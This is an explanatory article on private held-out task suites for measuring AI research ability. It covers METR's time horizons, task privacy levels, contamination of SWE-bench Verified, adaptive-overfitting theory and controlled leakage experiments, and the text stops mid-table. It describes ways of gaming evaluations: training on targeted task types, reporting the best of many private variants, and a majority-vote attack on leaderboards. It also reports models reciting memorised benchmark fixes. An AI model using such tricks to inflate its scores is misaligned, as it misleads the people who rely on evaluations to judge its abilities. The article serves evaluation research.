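# Private held-out task suites for measuring AI research ability

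## What private task suites are and what they are a compromise between

A private task suite is a set of unpublished test problems for AI models. The organization that writes and runs the test (the evaluator) asks the companies that train the models (the developers) not to keep the problems or train on them. Each problem comes with instructions, a working environment and a scoring rule. Some suites measure how well models do AI research itself, such as speeding up a training run or inventing a training method. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a prominent one.

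Researchers are interested in these suites because AI may speed up its own development. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research and development (R&D) into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They argue that automating this work could bring forward both the benefits of AI and its destructive uses, and could leave human overseers unable to keep up. The measurements can also help developers choose a model's safeguards, which many have committed to basing on tests of specific capabilities, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

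The cheapest way to measure research ability is a public benchmark, which anyone can download and run. But publishing a benchmark gives developers a target, and its text tends to end up in training data. Field trials avoid both problems. They measure uplift, which is how much faster or better people do real work with AI than without it, or with one AI model than with another. A developer can hardly game such a trial except by making its model more useful. But skilled participants are expensive, and METR (2026) says in a July note on AI optimisation work that an accurate experiment of this kind is very difficult to run. Private suites are meant to keep most of the speed of a public benchmark while closing off the easiest ways of gaming it.

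### How a public benchmark wears out

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the industry's standard test of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of its decline. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older set and kept 500. Each problem is based on a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The scoring program then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. One group fails on the old code and should pass after the change, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

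By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated what was limiting it. Its reviewers examined 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for features that the description left out. The faulty problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a model working only from the descriptions would have struggled to score much above 84%. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

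The other problem was contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original human fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number.

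These two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the description omits, only a model that already remembers the name can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning referred to release notes describing the parameter that the tests required. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same.

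Keeping the tasks private would have made the memorised fixes much less likely, but the tests would still have been broken, and fewer outsiders could have noticed.

Privacy also does not prevent targeting, which means training on tasks of the same type as those in a test without having seen the test. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint about METR's suite. The topic of every task was public, and only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 scored. A developer could therefore raise its model's score by training it on a few topics, perhaps without intending to. This is not obviously cheating, since a model trained to write code for graphics chips does get better at that. But the score is misleading when readers take it as evidence of general research ability and the improvement has not carried over to research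 in general.

### One task, from instructions to score

An AI R&D task is taken from the work of building AI systems. Kwa and colleagues describe the tasks in METR's suites as consisting of instructions, starter resources such as code and data, and a scoring function that returns a number between 0 and 1. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a useful example because METR has described its use in detail. It is a public competition to train a GPT-2 model, a small language model by present standards, as quickly as possible. In the experiment METR reported in July 2026, an AI agent (a model with software that lets it run commands) started from the training script that held the record in March, with a time of 85.56 seconds. The agent edited the script, tested its changes on four servers of H100 chips and kept the ones that made training faster.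 The score was the percentage by which training time fell.

Training time varies by chance from run to run, so METR ran the finished scripts again. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had made real improvements, although METR thought only about 70% of the best models' changes would satisfy the competition's maintainer.

To find out what a 1% gain is worth, METR interviewed two people who had contributed many records. Their answers implied that it takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then estimated what it would have cost to match the agent's results with human labour. Even after more than $10,000 of spending on agents, this cost was between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model.

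Because the competition is public, it is hard to choose a starting script. A recent script may already contain improvements that other agents found, which leaves less for the new agent to do. If the script is old, the model may have read about later records during training. The developer may also have trained the model on the problem directly, and METR notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they do this. Practice material is easy to find. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* turns past records into 19 public tasks, each with the previous record's script and optional hints.

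Evaluators use such tasks anyway, partly because a public competition lets them compare agents with human progress over time, as METR (2026) explained in April. In its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgement primarily on a related task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

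### Human baselines and the 50% time horizon

Most tasks don't come from a competition, so the evaluator has to pay for human results to compare against. A human baseline is the time or score of skilled people who attempt the same task under the same conditions. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, records their screens to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for success and speed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, for their 2025 paper. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt does not dominate, and estimated the length of tasks that nobody had completed.

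From these lengths METR calculates a model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model has a predicted success rate of one half. Each attempt first has to become a pass or a fail. In RE-Bench, METR's set of eight-hour machine-learning research tasks, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve for each model:

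$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. Rearranging gives the horizon for any other success rate, as METR (2026) set out in a March note on its modelling choices:

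$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. For *p* = 0.8 the bracket is 1/4, and 15 is about a quarter of 59, so *β* is close to 1. With *β* = 1 the formula simplifies to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*). The model's predicted chance of success is then 59/(59 + 240), or about 20%, on a four-hour task and about 11% on an eight-hour task.

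The horizon measures task difficulty. It does not measure how long a model can work unattended, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

It is also a rough measure. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The measure also depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tried real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes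 to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

### Degrees of privacy

Most of the tasks behind METR's horizons come from HCAST, its collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. METR labels each HCAST task with a privacy level, which indicates how much of the task is known to be publicly available. abstractapplic (2025), who wrote one of the tasks, explained the four main labels in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, and Thomas Kwa of METR replied with the number of tasks under each.

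| Label | What is known to be public | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private | Nothing; only METR has seen and used the task | 32 |
| Public problem | The problem, but not the solution | 22 |
| Public solution | The problem and the solution | 17 |
| Easy to memorize | The solution, in a form that a model could easily retain from training | 18 |

Two more tasks had a fifth label, "semi-private". So only about a third of these tasks were fully private, and 35 of the 91 had a public solution. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* similarly criticizes HCAST as a whole, where about 34% of the tasks have public solutions. By March 2026, after enlarging the suite, METR put the public share of all its tasks at about 15%. That figure appears to count tasks that are publicly listed with a request that developers not train on them, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

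The labels give an upper limit on how private a task is. As abstractapplic points out, METR cannot be sure whether a contributor has reused an idea elsewhere or posted a summary of the solution. Dates give firmer assurance, because a model whose training data ends before April 2024 cannot have trained on a task written that month.

Evaluators also differ in how much they reuse and expose their private tasks. A semi-private set is usually one that the evaluator has not published but has exposed to some outsiders, for instance by running it on several companies' models. A rotating set changes at intervals, ideally to tasks newer than the knowledge cutoffs of the models under test. With a single-use set, the evaluator uses each task for only one round of testing. Exposure falls from the first arrangement to the last, and the cost rises, because every new task needs a scoring function and a human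 baseline. METR had spent over $150,000 on baselines by May 2025, Kwa wrote in his reply to abstractapplic. New tasks must also match the old ones in difficulty, or a change in score may not reflect a difference between the models.

Stricter privacy requirements also reduce precision. Kwa estimates that keeping only the 32 fully private tasks of the original suite's 170 would widen the error bars by a factor of about 2.3, or more after accounting for the loss of the easiest tasks.

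### Who the tasks are private from

A developer's internal suite is hidden from the public and competitors, but not from the developer, which also trains the model. After its experience with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said it would keep investing in original, privately written benchmarks, which are less likely to have appeared in models' training data. But if a company keeps such tasks to itself, outsiders have to trust the company not to let them influence training.

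An independent evaluator can hide tasks from the developer, at least until the test begins. But most leading models run only on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the evaluator must send every prompt in the test through an online interface (an API). The usual protection is zero data retention, a promise by whoever serves the model not to store the prompts and outputs. METR requires this for its private tasks when it tests open models through an outside host.

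### The compromise

Private suites are close to public benchmarks in speed. METR first tests a model on a small development set, then has it attempt each task in a separate test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. With repairs and checks for cheating, the process takes at least one to two weeks. Field trials are slower. METR was still running a replication and extension of its earlier trial when it issued its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

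Private suites are also artificial, like public benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals or limited resources. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR has since tried to close some of this gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November 2026 update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to research, but they need human judges, which makes evaluation somewhat slower.

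| | Public benchmark | Private suite | Field trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for users: computing and engineering time | Higher: the evaluator pays for tasks, baselines and replacements | Highest: skilled participants and a controlled design |
| Speed | Hours to days | Days to weeks | Usually months |
| Resistance to gaming | Weak | Good against contamination while the tasks stay secret, weak against targeting | Strong |
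| Realism | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | High, if the participants and their work are typical |
| Checkability | High: anyone can rerun it | Low: outsiders cannot inspect most tasks | Moderate: researchers can share methods and data, but a repeat needs new participants |

The private suite's advantage over the public benchmark is thus almost entirely that it is harder to game, and it has four limits. Tasks may leak when the evaluator tests a model through its developer's API. Readers must trust the evaluator to write sound tasks and report the results fairly, sometimes under terms the developer helped set. For example, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 before METR signed off on it. Outsiders cannot reproduce the results, because METR shares its analysis code and raw data but not most of the tasks. Finally, even if no tasks leak, a suite becomes saturated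 as models improve, meaning that they solve nearly every task and the suite no longer distinguishes between them. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

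## Theory: how reported scores wear out a hidden test

A developer can overfit a test without seeing it. Suppose an evaluator keeps every task secret and reports only a model's overall score. The developer changes the model, requests a new score, and keeps the change if the score rises. After enough rounds, the model fits the peculiarities of those tasks, and its score overstates how well it would do on new tasks of the same kind. This is called adaptive overfitting. According to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), the usual statistical guarantees fail as soon as a team modifies its model in response to a score.

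How much this matters depends on the number of tasks, the number of scores the evaluator gives out, and how detailed they are.

### The error in a single score

Treat the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks, and let *p* be the share of the pool that a model would solve. Each result is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root:

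$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error on the 32 fully private tasks of METR's original suite is √(0.25/32), or 8.8 percentage points. On Fithian's 228 tasks it is 3.3 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a model that scores 50% on the smaller set could plausibly have a true rate between 33% and 67%. On the larger set the range is 44% to 56%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Kwa's factor of 2.3 for keeping only the private tasks is likewise the square root of 170/32.

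METR's six runs per task average out some of the luck within a task, but they don't reduce the luck in which tasks the evaluator happened to write.

### Many models, chosen in advance

Now suppose the evaluator tests *k* models, all chosen before anyone has seen a score. Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of one model's score being wrong by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²*n*). The probability that at least one of *k* scores is that far off cannot exceed the sum of the *k* separate probabilities, which is known as the union bound. Together they give:

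$$\Pr\{\text{some score is wrong by more than } \varepsilon\} \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the largest error to expect:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For δ = 5%, the error in percentage points is:

| Models tested | 32 tasks | 228 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
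| 27 | 33.0 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 40.7 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

The first row is wider than the intervals above because Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about *p* and is somewhat pessimistic. The error grows slowly down each column, less than doubling as the number of models tested rises from one to a thousand.

### Why the bound fails when scores guide the next model

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model chosen independently of the tasks. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt describe each new model as a function of all earlier models and their scores. Those scores came from the hidden tasks, so the new model depends on the hidden tasks.

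One can repair the bound by counting every model that the developer might have submitted after every possible sequence of scores. If each score can take *n* + 1 values, up to (*n* + 1)^(*k* − 1) sequences can precede the last model, so the error grows roughly as √(*k* ln *n* / *n*) instead of √(ln *k* / *n*).

Blum and Hardt also found an attack that does nearly this much damage and requires no knowledge of the subject. On a test of *n* yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits *k* random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each remaining list is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final list beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*). With 228 questions and 100 submissions, a normal approximation puts its score at about 65%.

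A private suite is less exposed to this trick because nobody can guess the answer to a research task at random. It is still exposed to the ordinary version, in which a developer keeps whatever raised the score, because that requires no guessing.

### The reusable holdout

Two classic remedies limit what the developer learns. The first comes from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). The paper first demonstrates the problem on simulated data with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples (the holdout), each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Because the labels were random, no classifier could truly do better than 50%. But an analyst who used the holdout to check which attributes correlated with the label, and then combined 500 of them, got a classifier that scored over 63% on the holdout.

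Their solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst submits a query, such as the accuracy of a classifier, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. If the budget *B* has run out, it gives no answer.
2. It computes the average on the training set and the average on the holdout.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold *T*, blurred with random noise, it returns the training average.
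4. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus noise, and reduces *B* by one.

An analyst who is not overfitting therefore learns only that the two averages roughly agree. Adding noise, a technique borrowed from differential privacy, hides the influence of any single example.

Dwork and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − β, all *m* answers are within τ of the truth until the analyst has overfitted *B* times, as long as the size of the holdout is at least of the order of

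$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}$$

The number of queries appears only inside logarithms, so the analyst can ask a huge number of them. Only the overfitted queries use up the holdout.

The constants in the proof are so large that 100 queries, with an error of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, require about 1.4 million examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these settings for direct use. Much looser settings prevented overfitting in their experiment with 10,000 examples, but that is still far more than any suite of research tasks contains.

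The idea may still be useful to evaluators, because the proof works for a first estimate from any source, not just a training set. A developer could state the score it expects based on its internal tests, and the evaluator could simply confirm that the private score is close.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their remedy for competitions, where people mostly care about the best score so far. The organiser chooses a step size η. When a new model beats the best published score by more than η, the organiser publishes the model's score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score.

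Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the published score can only improve about 1/η times. This leaves far fewer possible sequences of scores, so the union bound becomes useful again. With a good choice of η, the error in the best score is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

No method can achieve an error below the order of √(ln *k* / *n*), even for models chosen in advance. The competition platform Kaggle published every score to about five decimal places, and at that precision the majority-vote attack could produce an error of order √(*k*/*n*).

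The Ladder does little harm to honest competitors. When Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, using a version that sets the step size automatically, the rankings hardly changed.

With few tasks, however, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. For 27 submissions to a 228-task suite, the bound allows an error of more than 50 points whatever the step size. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) also overfitted the Ladder in simulations with small samples. They noted which variable had last improved the published score, added it to the model and started again. With about 40 leaderboard examples and no real signal, ten rounds brought the published error down to around 0.4, when the error on new data should have been close to 1. They suggested publishing an average over random resamples of the test data, which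 makes small improvements harder to detect.

### Reporting the best of many

A developer can also inflate a score without learning anything from earlier rounds, by testing many versions at once and publishing only the best result.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site allowed a few companies to test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4.

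Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. The probability that every error is below *x* standard errors is Φ(*x*)²⁷, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The largest error therefore has a median of 1.95 standard errors and a mean of 2.0, so the published score, which is the highest of the 27, is about two standard errors too high. A developer whose variants all have a true score of 50% would publish about 57% on a 228-task suite and about 68% on a 32-task suite.

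Real variants are not independent, since versions of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. If their errors have correlation ρ, the shared part raises or lowers all the scores together and gives no variant an advantage. Only the remainder counts:

$$\text{inflation} \approx 2.0\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\times \mathrm{SE}$$

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated such correlations for five fine-tuned versions of a small model. They got 0.46 by resampling individual questions, but 0.92 by resampling whole subjects in one of the two benchmarks. On 228 tasks, the inflation would be 4.9 points with the first value and 1.9 with the second. They also calculate that 27 correlated variants count as 5 to 19 independent tries when judging whether a lead is statistically significant, depending on the correlation. Outsiders can't know which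 figure applies, because the losing variants stay private.

When the variants differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. To isolate the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the Arena twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, but the experiment is simple and the gap is well within the published error margins. The result is worrying because ordinary noise was enough to gain several places.

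Selection inflates the top of a leaderboard even when every developer submits only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the two models tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified, with 79.2%, were overrated by 0.9 points. The median gain in the record during 2025 was smaller, at 0.8 points. They point out that private benchmarks have the same bias, because it comes from sampling noise. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so for a similar field of models it would be about 1.3 points on 228 tasks and 3.6 on 32.

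The straightforward fix is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and score it on another. This applies to evaluators too. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same bias when someone tunes a model's prompts on a benchmark and then reports the tuned result. METR's separate development set avoids the problem if METR makes all its adjustments there.

### Why older benchmarks held up

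For years, the theory seemed too pessimistic. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) replicated two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had long reused, using new test images collected in the same way as the originals. Accuracy fell, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Adaptive overfitting would have made the later models lose more, because they had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images.

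*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle scores each submission on two random parts of the test data and hides one score until the competition ends, so a gap between the two is a direct sign of overfitting. Some competitions had as many as 35,000 submissions, yet even among the best entries the gap was typically below one percentage point.

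Blum and Hardt had already offered an explanation. If researchers respond only when a new model clearly beats the old record, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule voluntarily.

This is good evidence that ordinary work on a large test does little harm, but much weaker evidence about private research suites. Most of the exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found had very small test sets, one with only 90 public examples. They attributed these exceptions to noise and other defects, so the exceptions don't prove that small tests get overfitted. But they suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting, about 44 times as many as in a 228-task suite.

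### What an evaluator can safely report

An evaluator with few tasks can compensate by giving out few scores. Suppose a developer receives three scores on a 228-task suite, each rounded to the nearest 5 points, before it submits a final model. Each score has 21 possible values, so there are 21³ = 9,261 possible sequences. Substituting this for *k* in the bound gives a worst-case error of 16.8 points for the final model, compared with 9.0 if the developer had received no scores. If the evaluator only reports whether each model passed a threshold, there are 8 possible sequences and the worst-case error is 11.2 points. A developer would have to exploit the feedback perfectly to cause errors this large, which is unlikely with three scores.

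So for an evaluator that tests a few finished models from each developer, adaptive overfitting is probably a smaller problem than sampling error. Selection among variants could easily be worse. The evaluator can prevent it by requiring the developer to name the version before testing, or by publishing every result, as Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to do.

Detailed reports are riskier because a list of passes and failures on 228 tasks gives a developer far more to work with than one percentage, although outsiders need such a list to check the evaluator's analysis. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that report several criteria, so that there are many ways of being the best. If the number of criteria stays fixed, the test size needed grows only with log *k*, as it does for models chosen in advance. Once the number of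 criteria reaches the order of log *k*, the test size must grow with √*k*.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. They used random rules that sent each prompt to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the attack produced a false winner, an entry that came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones, in an average of 48.5% of trials. The average rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard also revealed the separate task scores of any entry that no earlier one had beaten on every task. But the attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, which no evaluator of research ability would allow, and they leave open how often normal development causes such harm.

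### Using each task once

The most radical solution is never to reuse a test. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) argues for a steady supply of new tasks that all entrants attempt at the same time. Nobody receives a score on the final tasks before submitting, so every model is independent of them and the simple bound for models chosen in advance applies again.

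Sculley and colleagues worry more about leaks than about overfitting, and were surprised by how well ImageNet and Kaggle had held up against overfitting. As a rule of thumb, they consider a test leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it over a network to a model. A competition can avoid this by running all entries on isolated machines. In the Konwinski Prize, for example, entrants submitted models that the organisers froze for three months and then tested on software issues collected in the meantime. Outsiders can't rerun such a test on equal terms later, but Sculley and colleagues prefer a leak-free result to a reproducible one if they have to choose.

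All of them worked at Kaggle, which hosts these competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about independence is sound. Luck still favours the winner when a test is used only once. With 1,000 equally good entrants and independent errors, the top score would be about 3.2 standard errors too high.

The bigger obstacle is that entrants have to hand over their models. Under Sculley and colleagues' rule, an evaluator that can reach a model only through its developer's API must replace its tasks after one test.

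## Controlled experiments: how much seeing the test raises a score

Replacing tasks after every test is expensive, and is worthwhile only if exposure to the tasks raises scores. Outsiders can't determine this from released models, because they rarely know what was in the training data, and the tasks that leak may also be the easier ones. In a controlled experiment, researchers avoid both problems by training one model on the test items and another without them, keeping everything else as similar as they can, and comparing the scores.

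### How many copies it takes

Most early experiments used multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to pick one short option. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, used MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require a written solution. They trained models from scratch that were tiny by current standards, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed between 1 and 3,162 copies of the whole test, including solutions, into the training text. They compared each model with one of the same size trained on the same amount of text with no copies of the test.

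Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had never seen it, which solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The gain came purely from memorisation, since scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers.

The test is about 1.4 million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so 100 copies made up a very large share of the training text, from 2% for the largest model to about 20% for the smallest. The larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, even though the copies were a smaller share of their training text.

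A single copy did leave a trace in the cross-entropy loss, which measures how improbable a model finds the correct solutions. For each number of copies *R*, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve relating the loss to the computing power *C* used in training:

$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

*E* is the level that the loss would approach with unlimited computing power. Its estimated value was 3.594 for clean training text and 0.0347 for text with 316 copies of the test. Almost every model trained on even one copy had a lower loss than the clean limit, so by this measure adding one copy lowered the loss more than unlimited computing power would on clean text. That conclusion depends on extrapolating a long way from very small models, and one copy did not noticeably raise the test score.

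Experiments with more training text found smaller effects from a few copies. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), four copies raised the score of a 124-million-parameter model by 5 percentage points after training on 7 billion tokens. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and found that scores rose by about 1 point on questions repeated 4 times and 19 points on those repeated 144 times. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned texts to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. For the same number of copies, the models memorised texts better when the rest of the data was smaller.

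If a private task leaks onto the web once or twice, it probably raises a model's score only a little, because developers train on trillions of tokens. This is uncertain because their models are also far larger than those in the experiments, and a leak raises scores more in larger models.

### What later training does

Further training on fresh text reduces the effect of test copies in the training data. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models for up to 16 times as long, and the heavily contaminated models got worse at predicting the test solutions while the uncontaminated ones improved.

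The experiment also included fine-tuning, a shorter round of training, on MATH's separate practice problems. This lowered the loss on the test for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of it and raised the loss for models that had seen more. The loss on altered problems usually fell, so the contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the solutions they had memorised.

The forgetting may only be apparent. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, and put five copies of a mathematics test and a programming test into the first 2 billion. The contaminated models at first scored much higher than models trained on clean text, but the gap then shrank to almost nothing. It came back after either fine-tuning on clean practice problems or reinforcement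 learning (which rewards correct answers). The gap was above 2 points in all but one of the reported cases and reached 4 points for the smallest model.

After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also did somewhat better on similar tests they had not seen, so part of that gain was real, but after fine-tuning they improved only on the leaked tests.

The two papers don't necessarily conflict, since five copies is below the level at which fine-tuning did damage in the MATH experiment. But an evaluator should not assume that a leak no longer affects scores just because it happened early in training.

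Leaks into the fine-tuning data do more harm because there is much less other text to dilute them. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks. The same model averaged 61.2% after fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples, so a large amount of clean data raised the score more than seeing the test did.

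### Sampling and the length of the answer

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, scores roughly halved for lightly contaminated models but fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. With 316 copies of the test in its training data, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

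Reciting a long text is fragile because one wrong token can throw the model off. If every token had a 99.9% chance of being right, a model would complete 100 tokens about 90% of the time, 400 tokens 67% of the time and 10,000 tokens less than once in 20,000 attempts. In practice, later tokens are often easier to predict than earlier ones. The paper therefore models the loss at token *t* as *E* + *At*<sup>−α</sup>, which gives a probability of reciting all *T* tokens of

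$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-E(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right)$$

If *E* is above zero, this probability shrinks exponentially with length. If *E* is close to zero and α is at most 1, it shrinks more slowly but still goes to zero. With heavy contamination, α can exceed 1, and the probability then levels off at exp(−*A*/(α − 1)), so the model can recite solutions of any length. A higher temperature lowers the effective α, which can make the probability go to zero again.

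### Comparing each task with itself

The experiments so far can't easily separate memory from ability, because a model may solve a leaked problem without having memorised it. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, removes ability from the comparison by using tasks that nobody can solve without inside information. The models were Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B (7 and 31 billion parameters), and the tasks involved either database queries in SQL or short Python programs. The method has five steps:

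1. Write a task with a missing value, four candidates for it, and an arbitrary key. A private registry links the key to the right candidate, and nothing in the task reveals which one it is.
2. Run the program with each candidate on hidden test data. Keep the task only if one candidate passes everything and each of the others fails at least a quarter of the tests.
3. Split the tasks into two balanced halves, A and B.
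4. Train two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the same model. Adapter A learns the registry entries for half A, and adapter B those for half B. Each entry appears 64 times, in two formats. The other training examples are the same for both.
5. Give every task to both adapters 16 times. For each task, subtract the accuracy of the adapter that did not see its entry from that of the adapter that did, then average over all tasks.

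In symbols, for a set *F* of tasks, the estimated effect is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\left(\bar{Y}_{f,\text{exposed}} - \bar{Y}_{f,\text{unexposed}}\right)$$

Each task is compared with itself, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison. Both scores come from a trained adapter, so the general effects of training largely cancel out. Each row below covers 1,024 tasks, and the last two columns give the effect when the task was reworded or its tables and fields were renamed.

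| Model and task type | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect in points (95% interval) | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8–3.7) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
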